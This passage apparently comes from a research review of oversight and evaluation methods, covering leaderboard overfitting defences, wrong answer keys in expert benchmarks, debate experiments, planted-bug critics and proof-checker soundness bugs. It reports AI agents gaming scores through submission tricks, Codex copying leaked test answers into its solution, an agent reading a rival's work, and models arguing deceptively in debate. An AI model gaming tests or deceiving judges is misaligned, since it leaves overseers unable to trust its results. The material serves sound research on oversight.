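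This reassurance depends on how the agents search. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study had no labels on disk, but some of them evidently pursued the score in a similar way.

### Limits, fresh tests and untouched domains

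The obvious remedy is to allow fewer submissions. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed their agents' tricks only when it was very tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks.

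A server can also reveal less each time. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), so a thousand extra submissions matter far less than they do under plain scoring. Bertran and colleagues go further and reply with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". The number of possible histories of replies determines how much the agent could have learned about the test. If N histories are possible and the researcher accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the error is at most

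ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements allowed, there are about 14 million possible histories. On a test of 5,000 questions, the formula guarantees an error of at most 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, with 95% confidence for all seven together. If the server returned exact scores instead, each reply could take 5,001 values, and the same formula would allow an error of more than 20 points. Across eight datasets, agents with one-bit replies did as well as or better than those with full scores. But 4.7 points is nearly a quarter of a 20-point gap, so the guarantee can't separate methods whose PGR differs by 0.1.

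An agent that gets only one-bit replies can still work out individual labels by changing one answer at a time on its best submission and seeing whether the reply is yes or no. The Ladder's fixed margin makes this much harder, because one extra correct answer is too small a gain to register. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a related scheme, REUSE, for agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test each change on the same benchmark. It returns only pass or fail and divides a fixed error allowance among all possible decision histories. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), the share of changes wrongly accepted as improvements fell from as much as 20.7% under existing frameworks to zero in live experiments.

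Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise called Thresholdout, which lets researchers work openly on one labelled set and keeps a second hidden. If a model scores about the same on both, the researcher sees only the open score. Otherwise the procedure returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the coin-flip example, it prevented the false 63%. A weak-to-strong experiment would need two sets of trusted labels to use it.

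A fresh test set avoids these calculations if the researchers use it only once, after the search has ended. Kaggle ranks final submissions on labels that it didn't use for the public leaderboard. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes an agent that searched for ways to combine forecasts. The researchers assembled the held-out data, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after the agent had finished, so its files contained no copy. They warn that an agent with internet access could still have downloaded the data.

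It takes care to keep test answers from leaking into a method. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study on recordings of Quran recitation, the harness printed the expected answers in its failure reports, and the agent Codex wrote them into its solution. In another run, an agent read a competitor's unfinished work through a shared version-control database. Such leakage does not prove that the underlying method is bad. The researchers had predicted that Codex's solution would fail on new data, but its core algorithm generalized better than any other.

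New questions from the same source won't expose a shortcut that works throughout that source. If the most common answer to a maths problem is usually right, it will usually be right on new problems from the same source too. Wen and colleagues report that methods built on such patterns in maths and coding even passed the tests on differently distributed data. They recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did when they tried methods from chat on maths and coding. A shortcut that depends on how one dataset was put together is much less likely to work on a new one.

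Untouched domains are scarcer than fresh questions, because each needs its own trusted labels and stops being untouched once a researcher revises the method after seeing the result. Wen and colleagues kept the method fixed when they moved it to maths and coding, but allowed its settings to be retuned. Any retuning guided by scores on the new test sets would have turned them into validation sets too, and such retuning would be impossible on a task where nobody can check the answers.

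## How far can expert labels be trusted near the limit of human competence?

A test in an untouched domain needs a new answer key. Writing one is routine for a school exam, but when only a few specialists can answer the questions, they make mistakes and disagree, and hardly anyone else can spot the errors. Trusted labels therefore become less reliable well before the questions are too hard for anyone to label.

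### How GPQA's makers checked their key

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, suits sandwiching because its makers tested both experts and non-experts on it. Specialists wrote the questions so that clever outsiders could not find the answers by searching the web. The questions were then answered by other specialists, who had or were working towards PhDs in the field, and by highly skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists got 65% right and the outsiders got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

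GPQA's specialists chose something other than the keyed answer 35% of the time. Some of those keys may be wrong, but the specialists also made mistakes on sound questions, since two people in the same subfield may know quite different things. GPQA reports, from a review of all the specialists' responses, that in a quarter of the disagreements the specialist had admitted to a mistake or described how they made it. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. The remaining 26% of answers include wrong keys, ambiguous questions and mistakes that the specialists never noticed, in unknown proportions.

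These specialist percentages cover every question the makers collected, before any filtering. Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions on which both specialists chose the keyed answer and most of the outsiders did not. How much requiring the specialists' agreement reduces errors in the key depends on what causes those errors.

Suppose the writers get 100 of 1,000 keys wrong, and each of two specialists agrees with a correct key 80% of the time. Both specialists will then confirm 576 of the 900 correct keys. If the wrong keys are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, each specialist might arrive at the same wrong answer 10% of the time, and both will do so on only one of those 100 questions. Keeping only the keys that both confirm leaves one wrong key among 577. But if the wrong keys come from a belief that most of the field shares, the specialists will confirm them as often as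 the correct ones. Then 64 of the 100 wrong keys survive, and the error rate among the 640 remaining keys is still 10%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a later check, found few suspicious questions in Diamond. It used a statistical method from exam design to look for questions where the right and wrong answers do not fit the models' ability. It flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions in its pool, including six of the 165 from GPQA. A random draw of 874 would have included seven or eight GPQA questions.

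On the six flagged questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to agree on the same option, which the answer key marks wrong. The stronger models may share a misconception, which is plausible because GPQA's writers made the wrong options look right to non-experts, or they may be right and the key wrong. The audit counted the GPQA keys as correct because only experts could judge them, so settling the question would take more of the same scarce specialists.

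The double check discards the questions on which the specialists split, which are the ones closest to the limit of what people know. It also exaggerates the gap between experts and outsiders, since the way the makers chose the questions guarantees that the two specialists score 100% on Diamond.

### How a search for hard questions collects wrong keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went further towards that limit. It collected 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, with a prize pool of $500,000. People reviewed a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, which happened in about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

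The first filter tends to let through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5% have wrong keys. If the models are marked wrong on all 500 of those and answer 15% of the other 9,500 incorrectly, 1,925 questions get through. That is about 19% of submissions, close to the real proportion, and 26% of the questions that get through have wrong keys. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, more than half of what got through would have a wrong key. So as models improve, wrong keys make up a larger share of what the human reviewers, who had five minutes, must check.

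Phan and colleagues had outside experts audit two samples of 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, letting the question authors reply and cleaning up the dataset between the two rounds. The experts still disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of questions. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. The research organisation FutureHouse, relying on published literature, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

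Phan and colleagues defend the panel figure by noting that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer key. This is a fair argument against trusting a lone dissenter, but a lone dissenter may also be the only reviewer who has read the paper that refutes the key. Other questions rest on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't look up.

In a larger review, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models, and their own specialists, who made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the repairs changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores.

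One repaired question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers must say how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to "exactly always", as the algorithm implies. Which answer is right depends on whether the question is about the algorithm or the hardware.

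Some subjects are harder to judge than others. Among questions that failed the first pass, reviewers found 37% of the maths answer keys wrong and were unsure about fewer than 4%. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the keys and were unsure about most of the rest.

Zhai and colleagues then scored eight models on the original and corrected versions. The table shows accuracy (%) on text-only questions for the seven models whose exact scores they list.

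| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
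| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The repaired questions here are only those whose problem or answer changed. Every model does better on them than on the corrected test as a whole. We would expect this if many of these questions had passed the difficulty filter because they were faulty. The corrections don't change the ranking on the whole test, but on the repaired questions GPT-5.2 moves from third to first.

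There is a reason for caution. The reviewers used models' answers to find suspicious keys and sometimes to suggest repairs. Experts made the decisions, but a key corrected this way will probably drift towards what models already say. (Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models it scored, though Qwen did not gain noticeably on the others.)

Expert-written problems can contain many errors even in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an answer is right. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* for 12 June 2026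 records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed after human review, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (14%) but only 5 of the 300 in the lower tiers (about 2%). These numbers are small, and it may have had various reasons for removing a problem instead of fixing it. The corrections raised all scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts.

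### What wrong keys do to accuracy and PGR

The stable rankings have a simple explanation if the errors fall at random. On a question with two options, a student earns a point when it is right and the key is right, and also when both are wrong. If a is the student's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong keys, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With 10% of keys wrong, every score moves a fifth of the way towards 50%.

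| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy, e = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 60% | 58% |
| Student | 72% | 67.6% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 74% |
| PGR | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In PGR, the added e cancels in each subtraction, and the factor (1 − 2e) cancels between the numerator and denominator. On short-answer questions, a wrong answer will almost never match a wrong key, so measured accuracy is about a(1 − e) and PGR again stays the same.

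Random errors do make the measurement less precise. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 16 points instead of 20, so a one-point chance change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.063 instead of 0.05. Restoring the original precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many questions, where e is the fraction of keys that are wrong. That is about 1.6 times as many at 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Only the first two increases are practical for a test-maker.

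Label errors can reverse a ranking when a student has learned to make the same errors. Suppose a test has 100 two-choice questions, 10 of them with wrong labels. A student that knows every answer scores 90. A second student that has learned the same 10 errors and misses 5 of the other questions scores 95, although its true accuracy is 85%. The test therefore ranks the worse student higher, and adding more questions of the same sort would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

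A student could easily pick up such mistakes, for instance from the textbooks that misled the experts. The ceiling model is even more likely to, because its training labels often come from the same people as the test key. Suppose the second student above is the ceiling model, with a measured score of 95, and the supervisor is right on 60% of questions whether or not the key is. The supervisor then scores 58, and the student that knows every answer gets a PGR of (90 − 58)/(95 − 58), or 0.86. With a correct key, the supervisor would score 60, the ceiling 85 and the student 100, and PGR would be 1.6. The errors in the key would therefore make a student well beyond the experts appear to fall slightly short of them.

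Statistical audits are weakest against label errors that strong models share. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for questions where giving the keyed answer correlates poorly with doing well on the rest of the test, and passes the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark to an expert. In two benchmarks, one of them of grade-school maths problems, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. The faults included ambiguous wording, wrong keys, and automatic graders that rejected right answers because of their format. The method depends on strong models disagreeing with a wrong key. If they share the key's mistake, giving the keyed answer correlates with ability, and the question looks sound.

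### A few good labels or many poor ones

Humanity's Last Exam used five-minute reviews to collect thousands of questions. The same effort could have gone into checking a few hundred properly. For comparing two students, the formula above favours adding questions over checking each one more carefully, if key errors are random. Five questions, each with a 10% chance of a wrong key, carry about as much information as 3.2 questions with perfect keys, whereas one question checked by five experts carries only one question's worth. But adding more quick labels won't correct a mistake that all the quick labellers share. Finding it takes slower work, such as redoing a derivation or repeating an experiment.

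In training, how far expert labels can be trusted depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran a version of the weak-to-strong experiment in which the experimenter can also buy some trusted labels. A trusted label costs one unit, and a weak label, written by a language model with half a billion parameters, costs a tenth of that. The student, Llama-3 8B, trains first on the weak labels and then on the trusted ones. For each budget, Mallen and Belrose tried many ways of dividing it between the two kinds of label and kept the best.

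| Budget | Accuracy with the best mix | Weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | all |
| 65 | 70% | all |
| 257 | 77% | about 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | about 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | none |

The accuracies are averages over three sets of yes-or-no questions and are uncertain by one to three points. With a small budget, it is better to buy weak labels, because the budget covers too few good ones to teach the student much. With a large budget, good labels alone can teach the student everything it needs. A mixture does best with a budget in between. With 257 units, a 90% share of weak labels means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, which splits the money roughly in half. The weak labels teach the student what the task is, but after enough of them, spending the same money on good labels helps more.

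Mallen and Belrose also tried to get more accuracy from the same labelling budget. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65 units, and the quality of those labels hardly mattered. Saving the good labels for the questions where the partly trained student was least sure helped slightly at 257 units (79% against 77%), but this requires someone to label during training. The confidence method that had done so well with GPT-4 as the student brought no clear gain here.

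Stronger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, 256 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after ten labels, though this may be partly due to OpenAI's earlier training, which could have made MMLU especially easy for the model.

There is little evidence that this pattern holds for hard problems. If it did, a few hundred labels that experts had checked exhaustively might be enough to train a very capable student. But the tasks are ordinary yes-or-no questions with existing answer keys, and the label prices are invented. Near the limit of competence, even the best labels are less accurate, and they cost far more. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that it is unclear how far their setting resembles one that challenges human experts. They also didn't study methods meant to be right more than 99% of the time,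 because their benchmarks are not reliable enough to measure that.

### Four kinds of task beyond a single expert

When no single expert can reliably answer a question, a trusted label has to come from some other way of checking answers. Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on how their answers could be checked.

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A program can check answers to FrontierMath's original problems in seconds, but only by comparing them with a key that a mathematician had to work out. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* needs no answer key. Models have to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, resolved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI now lists 17 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or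 without AI. Computer code can similarly be checked with a test suite, although the tests can be faulty.

Other tasks can be checked in parts. No one person can judge a proposal for a new drug factory, but a chemist can check the reactions and an accountant the costs. Some of the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues could not settle may be checkable this way, since the reviewers tagged each with the kind of specialist it needs. An answer can be bad even if every part is correct, so labels for the parts are weaker evidence than a label for the whole.

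A third kind of label can only be checked later. After a year, for example, anyone can see whether a forecast or a choice of shares was right. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam that rest on a contributor's own experiments are similar, because another laboratory could repeat the work. Labels like these come too late for a decision that has to be made now, so they can only be used to score the method that produced the answer.

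The rest cannot be checked with the people and programs available. Some of the 689 unsettled questions are probably in this group for now, because the experts kept disagreeing or the answer depends on an assumption that the field has never standardised. The original exam still had an answer key for each of them and counted them towards each model's score.

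## Can experimenters create a competence gap whose answers they already know?

When no reliable expert is available, experimenters can take a question whose answer they already know and make it hard for the judge. They can weaken the judge, for example by withholding the text the question is about. They can also plant the answer themselves, for example by putting a bug into a piece of code and recording its location. The resulting competence gap is artificial, so an oversight method that closes it may not close a real one.

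### Judges who have not read the story

In Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, participants had five minutes with each story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. They used QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. The trusted label is the answer readers gave with unlimited time, and the judge has to choose between it and the most tempting wrong option.

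Two debaters who have read the story argue for opposite answers. On each turn a debater can write 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations that the software marks as genuine. After each round the judge states how likely each answer is, then stops or asks for another round. The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who ends at 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42, and one who declares a 50-50 guess at the start scores −1. The penalty for extra rounds keeps the gap open, since debaters with unlimited turns would eventually quote the whole story. In consultancy, a single consultant gets twice the space per turn and argues for the wrong answer half the time.

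Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debating team, and in some sessions GPT-4 took the debaters' place. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only models as debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a copy that had not seen the story picked the one it rated most convincing. The judges were 21 people and, separately, several language models. Khan and colleagues selected the human judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They deliberately did not select by accuracy, because doing so would have let the trusted labels influence the method.

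| Judges and debaters | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues: models judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

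The figures for people with the story are estimates based on other readers' answers. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. If 50% is the unaided score, human debate recovered 80% of the gap and human consultancy 56%. Khan and colleagues measured their human judges' unaided score on a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain from 60% to 88% is approximate.

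Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. When they made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. When they made consultants more persuasive, judges became less accurate. A developer can measure persuasiveness without trusted labels, but the researchers needed those labels to show that it raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy.

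### Debaters who play perfectly

Debate had no advantage over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' sessions with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

Any oversight method can look good if the dishonest side argues badly. Khan and colleagues tried debate on MMLU and found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own case. If the dishonest side always concedes, the judge is always right, and the experiment doesn't show how the method would work against a model that is trying to deceive. Michael and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their human debates, where the dishonest debaters may have missed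 winning strategies.

A 2026 experiment with images removes this doubt by using a task small enough for a computer to work out the best play. It improves on a toy experiment from the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The researchers divide an image, such as a handwritten digit, into 36 cells, and a weak judge sees only four cells and has to name what the image shows. A consultant sees the whole image, commits to an answer and chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four to undermine the first agent's answer. The trusted label is the image's label in the original dataset.

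On handwritten digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time when it saw four random cells of each image, while a similar classifier that saw the whole image was right 99.2% of the time. With the four most helpful cells, the judge also reached 99.2%, so choosing cells well could in principle close almost the whole gap.

The researchers first kept the judge fixed after training it on random cells, and let the agents search every possible line of play. They measured how often the first agent committed to the true answer. Debate beat consultancy on all six versions of the datasets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than an agent that committed to whatever the judge favoured on average over all possible selections of cells. The opponent helped mainly by stopping the agent from finding the rare selections that fool the judge.

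They then trained the judge on the cells the agents actually chose, with the agents searching a large sample of plays instead of all of them. When the judge also knew which answer the first agent had committed to, consultancy reached 94.4% on handwritten digits and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. No form of debate was clearly better than consultancy on any dataset.

So debate's advantage in this toy experiment depended on a judge that had not learned how the evidence was chosen. It is unclear how far this applies to people reading arguments. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every session, which gave the judges a chance to adapt, and debate still beat consultancy by ten points. The toy experiment also used small networks as judges, and its images offer little to argue about.

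### Lacking a text and lacking understanding

The usual objection to the QuALITY design is that its judges lack only the story. A judge who is shown the right page understands why a character lied to the captain as well as the debater does. But a layperson judging an argument in quantum chemistry may be unable to follow it even with every textbook open. GPQA's outsiders could search the web freely and still got most questions wrong.

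Khan and colleagues' own trials support the objection. They had GPT-4 debate MMLU questions with no hidden text and a weaker model, Claude 2, as judge. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions directly. When the same model served as debaters and judge, debate did worse than simpler prompting methods on nine of ten benchmarks. Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge was too poor at weighing arguments, and they thought the design was worth trying again with stronger models. These results come from models of 2023 and early 2024. A single kind of task also can't settle the matter, which is a reason to test debate on many, as a later study did with nine.

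When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments, model judges became less accurate, since a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, judges became more accurate than with both. So in this design, judges benefit when debaters choose evidence for them, but the debaters' explanations partly help whichever one is lying. A judge with unlimited time to think and a narrow view of the evidence wouldn't need anyone's arguments, because it could work them out for itself. Arguments should be most useful to a judge who can see everything but can't think it all through, and hiding the story from a judge doesn't create that situation.

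Still, some real gaps resemble a hidden story. A programmer overseeing the million lines of code in Burns and colleagues' example may understand any one function but have no time to read them all. The human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and the judges were right 84% of the time. That is encouraging for overseeing material too long to read, provided the judge can trust the excerpts.

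### Planted bugs and misleading summaries

Experimenters can plant an answer by putting a known fact into the thing being judged, without changing the judge's abilities. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes comments on code.

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT and edits it to introduce a subtle bug.
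2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. This description is the trusted label.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
4. Contractors compare several critiques of the edited code and rate, among other things, whether each one mentions the bug.

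When raters have a description of a planted bug, they only have to check whether a critique mentions it, and they agreed with one another more on this than on the other questions about a critique. Without a planted bug, they would have to decide whether each complaint in the critique was justified and whether it had missed something worse, which are the judgments that people are expected to find too hard.

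Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think it would be possible to find people who beat the models, but these reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

The label shows that one particular bug is present, but not that the rest of the code is correct. A critique that does not mention the planted bug but finds a worse one that ChatGPT made itself counts as a miss on this measure. This is one reason the contractors also rated how comprehensive each critique was.

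An earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), took a similar approach by having people write deliberately misleading summaries. Model-written critiques helped other people find both these intentional flaws and natural flaws in ordinary summaries by models and people. The help with natural flaws is mildly reassuring about using planted ones.

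### Problems built backwards from the answer

An experimenter can also choose the solution first and build a problem around it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and any two of them know each other with a probability of one half. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will normally have about 15 members, and finding it takes an enormous search. If the experimenter picks 30 people at random and introduces them all to one another, those 30 are almost certainly the largest such group, and the experimenter knows this without searching. A solver who proposes a group of 20 can prove that its members all know each other but can't easily check whether a larger group exists, while the experimenter can see immediately that the answer is wrong.

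But the construction leaves a trace. Each of the 30 knows about 514 people on average, compared with 500 for everyone else, so a solver can start with the best-connected people and do better than it would on a problem that nobody had built. McAleese and colleagues checked for similar traces in their planted bugs by training classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly and larger ones improved smoothly, so the edits seem to have left no simple trace.

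Few tasks can be built backwards from a known answer. For Cotra's example of health advice, an experimenter could invent a patient by choosing a disease and writing down the symptoms it causes, but only for diseases that doctors already understand. The resulting case may be too hard for the judge, and even for every expert who isn't told the answer, but building it requires knowledge that somebody already has.

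### Right verdict, wrong reason

Planted errors also let experimenters check why a judge rejected an answer. Suppose two judges each reject 80 of 100 flawed proofs. One finds the error in all 80. The other finds it in 50 and rejects 30 more because the writing is sloppy. Their accuracy is the same, but if the next model makes the same errors and writes neatly, the second judge will reject only 50.

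*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, argues that oversight experiments therefore need labels for the location or nature of each error, as well as for the verdict. The paper also argues that these labels would help explain the result if debate works less well on harder questions. The judges may be finding the debates harder to follow, or the debaters may be winning with bad arguments. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations, but a researcher who knows where the real flaws are can check whether the debaters are pointing to them.

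Their five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with long solutions that experts have marked as correct or annotated with specific errors. Models made some of the errors unprompted, and models or experts introduced others on purpose. On the science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was clearly worse at identifying the error.

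In the hardest test, the task was to say what was wrong with arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program was correct, but for a wrong reason. The best model succeeded on 40% of them and human programmers on 26%. On the full set of flawed arguments, most of which reached the wrong verdict, the model succeeded on 77% and the programmers on 60%. People and models both seem to check an argument less carefully once they agree with its conclusion, although experts may also describe the flaws in some arguments differently.

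That ambiguity makes location labels noisier than verdicts. When Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed version of a science solution, it named the same first error as the person who wrote the flaw only 79% of the time. A Claude model judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds another source of mistakes.

### Are planted errors easier to find than natural ones?

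If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, an experiment will overstate what a judge or critic can do. Software testers, who have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain, face the same problem. Suppose a tester plants 100 bugs and a reviewer finds 80 of them, along with 40 natural ones. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the code had 50 natural bugs and 10 remain. If the reviewer finds natural bugs at half that rate, the code had 100 and 60 remain.

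McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural ones that contractors had caught while rating ChatGPT's answers. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, the opposite of what the objection predicts. But the sample of natural bugs biases the comparison towards this result, because it includes only bugs that people had already noticed. It leaves out the ones people miss, which matter most for oversight.

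Planted bugs also differ in kind from natural ones. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. But critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse on both kinds, according to an automated evaluation.

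The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, to look for errors that people had missed. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Contractors who re-rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably did find real errors, but nobody had planted them, so the researchers had no labels for measuring how often a critique convinced the second contractor of an error that wasn't there.

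One experiment in the paper did combine natural errors with labels that did not depend on a person noticing the errors. The researchers sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems and used each problem's test suite to find one that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The model's critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because they used far more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them. The critic was also an early version that wrote a single critique of each solution.

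They suggest that models could plant the bugs in future, since a model's deliberate mistakes should look more like its accidental ones than a contractor's do. The bugs would also no longer be limited to those a contractor can think of. But once models plant bugs too subtle for people to understand, contractors can't confirm that the edit broke the code, and the label will have to come from running it.

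## Can machine-checked proofs and programs replace the experts?

Running a piece of code to see whether it works gives a label that people can trust without understanding the code. An oracle is any program that returns trusted labels. Examples include test suites, programs that check formal proofs, and programs that score proposed solutions to optimisation problems. Oracles seem like a natural way past the limit of human competence, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

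### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a specialist can fill in, so judging a proof takes another specialist. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in early 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

In Lean, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and software expands the proof into a tree of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step applies a fixed rule to an axiom or to something already proved. For instance, the rules allow "B" to follow from "A implies B" and "A", but a proof that concludes "C" from them fails. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative proof effort, calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted part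 of Lean. The rest of the software may have faults, and the person or model that wrote the proof may make mistakes, but the kernel should still reject a bad step.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system, that covers the bytes of the compiled program. The researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the proofs and did not inspect them, because the proof checker Rocq would reject a faulty one. They worked instead on the overall plan and the intermediate statements, and their prompts to the agents came to about three times the length of the paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 in the process.

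Kernels have bugs too, and a soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement, which can then be used to prove anything. In July 2026 the release notes of Lean (2026) reported one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs was not affected. Six days later, Lean fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did work against that tool. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

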